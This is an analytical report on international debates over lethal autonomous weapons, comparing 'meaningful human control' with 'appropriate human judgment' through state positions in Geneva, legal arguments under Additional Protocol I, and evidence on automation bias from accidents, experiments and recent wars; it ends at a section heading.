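The United Kingdom's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* uses both kinds of adjective. "Context-appropriate human involvement" varies with the weapon and its use, but it "must result in meaningful human control". This minimum does not seem entirely fixed, because the control must be sufficient to satisfy British policies and ethical principles as well as IHL, and Britain can change its policies and principles by itself. The contextual factors include the nature of possible threats and "temporal factors", so a lack of time could presumably justify less involvement.

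The United Kingdom also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Few governments would admit to owning a weapon that met this description, so it is hard to tell from this statement which weapons the UK would refuse to build.

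In 2022 France and several other European governments proposed a two-track formula, quoted by Reaching Critical Will. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and ensure "appropriate human control" over the rest. The word "completely" would make the ban very narrow, because a weapon would fall outside it if a commander ordered the launch and set a boundary. France's answers in May 2025 were more demanding. It wanted mission parameters limited in time, space and objectives, and an operator able to monitor the system's reliability during its deployment. The monitoring requirement seems to exclude the six-hour radar search without a radio link, which the 2022 ban would have permitted.

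China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes banning "unacceptable" weapons, which have five basic characteristics:

- a lethal payload;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started;
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- learning that expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

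The proposal covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so a weapon with a working off switch would fall outside it. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful, whatever its other characteristics. China describes "acceptable" weapons strictly, as always under human control and able to be suspended by people at any time. The radar-hunting munitions without a link fit neither description, because they cannot be recalled but do not attack indiscriminately or teach themselves new abilities. Each country would decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

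Russia rejects a common threshold. In May 2025 it objected that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" has no general relation to international law and is subjective. It accepted that people can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, by intervening or deactivating it in time, and by testing it in realistic conditions. But it held that each state should decide which forms and methods of control to use. Russia's alternative to a standard it calls subjective would leave each state to judge for itself whether its means are good enough, even if, as Russia might argue, IHL fixes the result and states are free to choose only the means.

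The United States opposed the term on similar grounds, arguing that its application would vary "depending on the state and its policies". The application of "appropriate levels of human judgment" varies in the same way. American officials could reply that their directive binds one department, where senior reviewers can settle what the phrase means, and that nobody could settle it for all the parties to a treaty. That distinction is reasonable, but it is also a reason to write a minimum into the treaty.

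The United States proposed agreeing on specific measures instead, and asked in March 2025 why delegates would still need the label if they managed that. Earlier in the same debate, Norway had argued that the label gives direction to the work and has an expressive function, but accepted that the measures would ultimately determine the label's content.

By January 2026 Human Rights Watch, one of the main advocates of "meaningful", had moved close to that view, telling the Chair that the characterization was "more important than the specific term". It asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or, in the draft's words, context-appropriate human judgment and control. The draft required states to ensure such control, but did not make clear that a weapon without it was prohibited. Human Rights Watch also wanted to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's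 effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. With both changes, a government could hardly defend a weapon whose operators cannot predict what it will do, even if the treaty used the word "appropriate". If the treaty required "meaningful" control but lacked these changes, Crootof's third state could still claim to comply by pointing to its programmers.

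## Evidence on whether people in the process exercise judgment

A treaty could define "meaningful" or "appropriate" strictly and still achieve little if the person overseeing the machine approves whatever it proposes. Campaigners and the United States both assume that people who have enough information, time and authority will use them to judge. Accident inquiries, experiments and reporting from recent wars provide evidence on whether they do. Most of it concerns people who review a machine's classification or recommendation before anyone fires, so it applies more directly to air defence and targeting software than to a loitering munition that picks its own target after launch.

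### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

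According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, three minutes passed between classification and the Tornado's destruction, presumably including the missile's flight. By either figure, the crew had more time than the warship's operator in the earlier example, who had ten seconds for each interception.

The British board traced most of the causes to earlier decisions by people outside the crew. Programmers had given the Patriot's computer very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on those in use all over the world, and an ordinary descent towards the airfield met them. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.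 They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The board thought that if the battery had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but considered the rules themselves a contributory factor.

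The Patriot crew had control in the sense that they could have waited, and they made a check before deciding to fire. But nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system whose classification they were supposed to question. The engagement would have satisfied a rule that required only a human decision to fire, whether the rule called this control or judgment. It would have failed the versions of meaningful human control that require adequate information about the target.

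A day after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 over Najaf, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two fatal shootdowns as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The organizational practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this worse.

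Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often, because there is no inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm. People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment.

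### What air-defence practice has made normal

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) argue that the problems with air defence go beyond individual accidents. They draw on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and on well-known failures, including Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. In Bode's (2021) summary, decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific situations where armed forces use force, and this has set a precedent for what counts as such control.

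This argument is a problem for the common practice of basing the threshold on existing weapons. Horowitz and Scharre derived their components of meaningful human control from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and governments in Geneva often cite air defence to argue that a proposed requirement goes too far. If the human role in those weapons has already shrunk to approving a computer's classification, a standard based on them will treat that role as sufficient. "Appropriate" is more vulnerable to being weakened in this way because it sets no minimum, but "meaningful" could be weakened too if states define it by their existing practice.

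A catalogue can document which tasks a system automates and which it leaves to the operator, but not what operators are thinking during an engagement. Failures are a poor sample of how operators usually behave. It is also hard to show that control has declined without knowing how much there was before. Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War had no computer to defer to, and they also shot down aircraft on their own side. Bode and Watts have stronger evidence for the precedent than for the size of the decline.

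### When the machine's advice is wrong

In experiments, researchers know when the machine is wrong, so they can measure behavior that they can't measure from accidents. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice despite good reason to follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, published in 2024, is the usual baseline for military questions. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of partly hidden aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly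 tested or still in testing, and whether the identification was correct.

The estimated chance that participants changed their answer after receiving the AI's input was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, and the figures measure how often people relied on the AI rather than how often they were wrong, since some participants switched to the right answer.

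In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The most useful rounds were the easier ones, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the members of the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

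These rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the number of trials suggests that they include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, the public answered correctly 52 percent of the time and the cadets 77 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35 percent of the public's correct answers (18.2 ÷ 0.52) and 11 percent of the cadets' (8.3 ÷ 0.77).

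Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

The cadets' results support the American approach, which relies heavily on training, though the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and the public answered the survey three years earlier, when fewer people used AI. Less reassuringly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). The advice was right or wrong at random under either description, though Kahn and colleagues see this result as well-calibrated trust. Like the cadets, real operators would depend on assurances about testing that they cannot check.

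### People who cannot check the answer

People defer to a machine far more when they have no good way to verify what it tells them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and the other with 423 online. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which they did not know was random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

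When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online, even though they had committed to an answer before hearing the robot's. Their accuracy when it disagreed fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. The robot's manner made little difference, and even a version that showed its answer only in a text box changed people's minds 65.1 percent of the time.

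Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on military procedure or use soldiers as participants. Deferring was also more reasonable than it looks, since people who are unsure of their memory have some reason to trust a partner that seems competent. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers who can refuse a recommendation but have little else to judge it by than about careless reviewers.

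Expertise does not stop people from following wrong suggestions from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

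The radiologists could see the mammogram, unlike Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on memory. But the radiologists had just watched the system get ten cases right. This result is a problem for weapon reviews, because a targeting system that passes demanding tests will give its operators the same reason to relax. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones.

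Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that too little reliance on AI was more common than too much.

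### Experiments with soldiers and trainee officers

In a 2024 Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels would change decisions to shoot. They had 81 military cadets play the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

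The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a rifle than when he held a camera, so many of their mistakes would have killed someone harmless. Accurate labels did not detectably prevent these mistakes. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

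In a larger experiment that came closer to actual targeting, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). More detailed information removed the difference.

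This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. It compares trust in AI with trust in human analysts but does not measure how well people review recommendations from either. A unit could trust the AI slightly less than its analysts and still approve nearly everything from both.

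It is also unclear whether the extra information improved decisions or only made people more comfortable with the AI. The abstract describes "more thoughtful evaluations", but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Participants in all these experiments kept the final decision, so the results are evidence about judgment but provide little evidence about whether people can stop a weapon after launch. They count against any rule that treats the power to approve or refuse as proof that someone has thought about the target, whether the rule requires "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". People did better when they could check the machine's answer against something else, which is a reason to specify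 what reviewers must be able to see.

### Reviewing targets in Gaza

The best-known wartime reports concern decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to people but does not fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. These systems matter here because a person reviews each recommendation, the safeguard many people mean when they ask for a human in the loop.

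In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. A reader on Schneier's blog quotes a passage from the Israeli experiment that cites reports suggesting the same 20 seconds and gives a total of more than 37,000 targets.

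The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. War on the Rocks (2026) calls the reporting politically contested. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

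Israel's use of AI to help produce targets is therefore well established, but the length of the reviews is an allegation. If officers approved strikes after 20 seconds, they were close to Article 36's person at the button, and they exercised little judgment and had no meaningful control. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders exercised judgment when they decided how confident the system had to be, and the objection is to the threshold they chose. Setting a threshold could satisfy a rule that lets people judge in advance, but it would not satisfy one that requires an informed decision on each attack.

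If the reviews were short, that was also a choice. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 targets would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 people working ten-hour shifts could finish in under two weeks. A large military can find 50 reviewers, though ten minutes may still be too little time to decide whether to kill someone.

### Speed and scale in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provides better figures on the pace of strikes, though not on what reviewers did. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an American platform that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. The total reached 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that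 Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but individual reviews may have taken longer because many teams work at once and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Their opinion is informed, but nobody has published review times that would confirm it.

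The number of people who examine targets may matter as much as speed. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven before the war so that 20 people could match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ekelhof's argument for distributed control relied on the many specialists who examine a target before a pilot takes off. If software does most of their work, fewer people have a chance to notice that a record is out of date.

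An outdated record may have led American forces to hit a school in Minab, the war's most notorious strike. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* puts the death toll at nearly 200 civilians. It attributes the strike to what appears to be faulty historical data, and calls this a human error caused by a lack of diligence in checking intelligence. RUSI infers that AI tools were "almost certainly involved" somewhere in the process, but this does not establish that an AI proposed the school as a target. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On RUSI's account, people had ample control over the attack but used poor judgment about the information.

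Defenders of these systems stress that people still decide. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI only assists with the steps leading to a strike or controls them. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favours using AI to select targets because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. Neither argument shows that reviewers have time to do their part well. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of the Maven software in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

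Shereshevsky worries more about the pace of targeting than about automation bias. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Reviewers might approve each target correctly and still take part in far more destruction than before. Neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate human judgment" addresses this, because both apply to the quality of human involvement in an attack and not to the number of attacks.

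### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine also has decision-support systems, such as Delta and Kropyva. Its war with Russia has produced a different kind of autonomy, drones with terminal guidance, which both sides use. The operator finds a target on the drone's video feed and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the link. Under the American directive, such a drone is normally semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

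The drone operator is in nearly the opposite position to the person reviewing Lavender's output. The operator has looked at a particular vehicle and decided to attack it, but may be unable to stop the attack afterwards. Terminal guidance therefore raises a problem of control more than of judgment. The problem is small if the software guides only the last few seconds of flight, and grows if the lock can slip from a military truck to a civilian one beside it.

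A drone that searches for its own target would be an autonomous weapon in the full sense. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armed forces usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, but that some appear able to apply force without it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a person or the software chose the target, since the wreckage and the video may look the same either way. Compliance with a treaty that required human judgment would therefore be hard to verify, unless armed forces recorded who selected each target and when.

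## New rule or restatement: the legal force of each phrase

International law does not clearly oblige armed forces to keep records of who selected each target. Governments disagree about whether it requires human control at all. One view is that IHL already implies human control, because its rules address the people who plan and decide on attacks. Another is that human control would be a new rule, needed because existing law does not specify how much control is enough. Israel, Australia and others regard human judgment as a way of complying with the law, not as a separate legal requirement.

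### Whom Article 57 addresses

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC argues from wording like this that, because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law works only through what people decide and do. Machines can perform technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the experts on 1 September 2026 that control over a weapon's effects was therefore not a new standard.

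Article 57 supports this argument better for the period before launch than for the period after it. Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack that turns out to be unlawful "shall be cancelled or suspended", but it does not specify who must do this. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) is not assigned to anyone either. The drafters of 1977 presumably saw no need to name anyone. A government could now argue that a Harpy that breaks off when a radar goes silent has suspended the attack as well as an officer could. The ICRC could reply that someone still had to judge whether this function was good enough, but that judgment is also made before launch.

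Much also depends on when an attack begins. If it begins when the munition selects a radar, no person decides on that attack, and the duties in Article 57(2)(a) apply to nobody. The ICRC avoids this result by treating each engagement of a target as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. It compares this with the CCW's amended mines protocol, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The comparison supports this reading, but the ICRC's other reason, that only people can make the legal assessments, comes close to assuming the point in dispute. The ICRC acknowledges that views on the question differ.

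The experts' earlier consensus reports also give this position some support. In 2019 they affirmed that human judgement "is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Their 2023 report affirmed that control is "needed to uphold compliance". The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that this principle should guide a treaty even if the treaty does not list human control as a requirement. The consensus reports are not binding, but they make it awkward for a government that joined the consensus to argue later that human judgement or control is unnecessary.

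In the September debate, Denmark accepted that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but maintained that an attack using an autonomous weapon always requires some form of human involvement to comply with existing rules.

### What a new rule would add

"Some form" of involvement could mean a single decision at launch, and several governments want more than that. Sri Lanka argued, according to United Nations transcripts, that the existing framework was not designed for algorithmic warfare and that specific, binding operational rules are needed. Belgium wanted the text to go beyond restating IHL and explain how control and judgment work for these weapons. At the preparatory meeting later that month, Austria called for legal clarity to prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations.

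Armies already apply "feasible" and "excessive" without numerical definitions, which weakens the case for a new rule based on the missing threshold. The measures that supporters defended in September would not have supplied a threshold either, since the ICRC itself pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. A treaty containing them would require a commander to limit a search for radars, but would not settle whether 400 square kilometres is too large.

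The ICRC's August 2026 working paper contains proposals that would more clearly change the law. The ICRC calls the provisions it wants to add "additional and complementary to existing IHL". One would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Enemy soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets, so this ban would rule out some attacks that IHL now permits. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

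The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An army may lawfully attack a farmhouse that enemy troops have occupied, but under this provision it could not use an autonomous weapon to do so. Both provisions would remove many of the situations in which people find it hardest to agree on how much human involvement is enough, without mentioning control or judgment. This may be more useful than replacing "meaningful" or "appropriate" with a better adjective.

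Campaigners take a risk whichever way they argue. If they call human control a new rule, opponents can infer that the law permits weapons without it until a treaty comes into force. If they say existing law already requires it, they appear to concede that a treaty is unnecessary. Russia and the United States maintain that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. The ICRC divides the question, treating control over effects as part of existing law and the limits on targets as additions to it.

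### Judgment as a means of complying

Israel told the experts that judgment and control are not "a standalone rule of IHL" and that a state may use them to help it comply, according to the United Nations transcript. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome IHL requires rather than how people reach it. The draft's measures would then apply only "where appropriate". Australia similarly described control and human judgment as a means to comply, not a distinct obligation, and would not support wording that made the measures mandatory in all circumstances. In 2025 the United States called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a new term and not an IHL requirement, as Reaching Critical Will recorded.

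Israel's focus on outcomes fits the rule of distinction fairly well, since that rule forbids attacks on civilians however they come about. It fits the rules on precautions less well, because those are largely about process. Suppose a commander has time to check a building but attacks it without doing so, and it turns out to be an ammunition store. The target was lawful, but the commander still failed to do everything feasible to verify it. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but its proposed wording kept "precautions in attack" among the requirements that apply.

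The dispute is then about whether human judgment is a possible means of compliance or a necessary one. If nobody can comply with the rules on attacks without human judgment, a state that leaves it out breaks those rules every time, even though no separate rule requires it. The United States is nearer to this view than Israel, because it treats a few measures, including a responsible chain of command, as always necessary. It explained that feasibility affects how thoroughly people carry out these measures, but not whether they need to.

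A separate rule would still matter in some cases. Suppose the commander in the earlier example launches the six-hour search without a radio link, and the munitions destroy only three enemy radars. According to Digital Watch, an earlier draft would have prohibited states from employing LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. If such a rule required people to be able to act on new information, the launch would breach it despite the good result. On Israel's view, a critic would have to show that the commander neglected distinction, proportionality or precautions. That requires evidence of what the commander knew and considered, which armed forces seldom release.

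### Türkiye's statement and the states outside Additional Protocol I

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that "must" refers only to each state's existing obligations, that the text sets no new standard of control or judgement, and that accepting the wording does not acknowledge it as settled customary law. It added that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

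Although the report does not bind anyone, lawyers sometimes cite consensus documents as evidence of what states accept as customary law. If someone later cites the report to show that custom requires human control, Türkiye can point to its statement. On the usual view, a state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming can also avoid being bound by it.

The statement does not settle what other governments agreed to. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair listed a "requirement" of control and human judgment among the report's contents when he presented it the following week. Human Rights Watch also reads the report as containing such a requirement. Türkiye could accept that people need control and judgment to comply with IHL while denying that this adds to any state's obligations. The disagreement would reappear if someone accused a state of breaching the requirement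 but no other rule.

States outside the Protocol can have more to fear from a claim to restate existing law than from a proposal for a new rule. A new treaty binds only the states that join it, but if custom already requires human control, the duty applies to weapons that those outside states own today, and they never had a chance to refuse it. In its statement, Türkiye guards against both possibilities by denying both that the text creates a new standard and that it records settled custom. A restatement is less threatening to parties to the Protocol because they already owe the duties in Article 57.

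Norway's case for reassessing an attack after launch, for example, rests on Article 57's duty of constant care. A state that is not party to the Protocol can deny that it owes this duty in the form Norway describes. Weapon reviews raise a similar difficulty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the experts that Article 36 makes reviews a legal obligation, but the article binds only parties to the Protocol. The ICRC would answer that even non-parties must determine whether their weapons can comply with IHL, because every state must respect IHL.

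Governments outside the Protocol do not all take the same position. Pakistan, also a non-party, wanted the measures of control to be mandatory. Some non-parties have also accepted similar rules in another treaty. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye all joined the CCW's amended mines protocol, which repeats the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the test of proportionality. In September the United States drew on the mines protocol when it proposed measures to neutralize a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. Non-parties may therefore find a duty easier to accept in a treaty about one kind of weapon, whose terms they negotiated themselves, than as an interpretation of a treaty they never joined.

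### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Supporters of a new rule also argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. Suppose a munition in the radar search misidentifies a ferry's navigation radar as an air-defence radar and kills dozens of passengers. No court can try the munition. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, but the commander did not choose the ferry and may not have known it was there, and the engineers who wrote the software did not intend to attack one. The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply here because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime.

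According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka warned that if control becomes a purely technical exercise, it will be exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure. Panama wanted to keep human control in the text partly so that people could determine who is legally responsible for a violation.

The reply is that commanders and states remain responsible, because the law places its obligations on them and not on machines. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, without proof that a particular soldier meant to break the law. Individuals can also be liable. In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones. A commander might be guilty on that standard if they expected the search to cause about one wrong engagement for every four missions and launched it without caring whether civilians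 were aboard the boats.

This reply is convincing for states and reckless commanders, but it does not cover two kinds of case. One is ordinary carelessness. An engineer who tests the software badly, or a commander who misreads a briefing, has probably not committed a war crime, although national law may allow some punishment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had even followed the rules of engagement.

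The other is an attack that breaks no rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and expected little civilian harm, sinking the ferry may have been a lawful mistake, in which case the state has no violation to answer for. The same is true when an ordinary bomb's guidance fails. This is a gap in the protection of civilians more than in accountability, but autonomous weapons could widen it if they make such mistakes more common.

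A duty of control could narrow both gaps, because launching a weapon whose effects nobody could limit would itself be a breach. The state would be responsible for the launch whether or not anyone intended harm. A duty of judgment would help investigators if it required a named person to assess each attack. Neither duty would create a new crime unless the treaty or national law also did so. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) claims that accountability requires meaningful human control. This seems too strong for states, which can be responsible for weapons that nobody controlled, but it is more plausible for individuals.

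### Human dignity and the Martens Clause

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons complied perfectly with IHL. The ethical argument is that a person should not die because a sensor matched a profile, without anyone considering that person's life. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* argues that moral responsibility and human dignity both depend on people deciding whether to use force.

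Supporters connect this argument to the law through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 Hague convention. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW's preamble contains a version of it, so the clause also matters to states outside Additional Protocol I. Armenia told the experts in September that it attached particular importance to the draft's reference to the clause.

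Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. Dignity is a better argument for banning weapons that target people than for requiring a particular level of control over weapons that target radars. Soldiers killed by artillery have seldom been considered individually either, though someone at least decided where to fire.

### What a state would commit itself to

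The legal force of each phrase also depends on the document that contains it. The table assumes that meaningful human control includes understanding the weapon and being able to limit its effects, and that appropriate human judgment has no agreed minimum.

| Commitment | Treaty: meaningful human control | Treaty: appropriate human judgment | Political declaration, either phrase | National policy, either phrase |
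|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems it could not acquire | Those whose effects users cannot understand or limit, if the treaty covers acquisition | Those that leave no room for the judgment the state considers appropriate, if the treaty covers acquisition | None by law | Those its own officials reject |
| Limits on use | Targets, area and time that let users direct the effects | Limits that the commander judges necessary | A promise without legal force | Orders to its own forces, which it can change or waive |
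| Reviews | A check that users can control the effects | A check that users can exercise judgment | Voluntary | As strict as the state chooses |
| Training | Users learn the system's behaviour and likely effects | Users learn enough to judge an attack | Encouraged | Compulsory if the policy requires it |
| Liability | The state answers for a launch without control | The state answers if nobody exercised judgment | Only under existing law | Existing law, plus internal discipline |
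| What others could verify | Some technical limits, if the treaty provides for inspection | Little without records of who decided what | Public statements | Whatever the state publishes |

The type of document a phrase appears in often matters more than the phrase itself. States could promise meaningful human control in a declaration that doesn't block any weapons purchases. The American directive uses the weaker phrase, appropriate human judgment, but gives named officials the power to stop a weapon.

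A treaty would also need provisions that neither phrase supplies. Under the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep only the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. An inspector could count weapons, but would need access to software and test results to tell which of them the rule covered. Türkiye's refusal to share source code or training data shows how hard that access would be to get.

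It is still undecided what kind of document the Geneva talks will produce, because the Review Conference of November 2026 did not agree on a treaty mandate (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A government can therefore accept fairly strict wording on control now and resist later if others try to make it binding.

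## How the wording changed in the Geneva drafts, 2014 to September 2026

In September 2026 the experts adopted the wording "control and human judgement", the fifth version of the phrase in just over two years. Successive drafts put control first, then judgement, then control again. Each change pleased some governments, and those that lost out usually asked for concessions in the surrounding sentences. Those sentences came to matter as much as the phrase.

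### Before the drafts, 2014 to 2023

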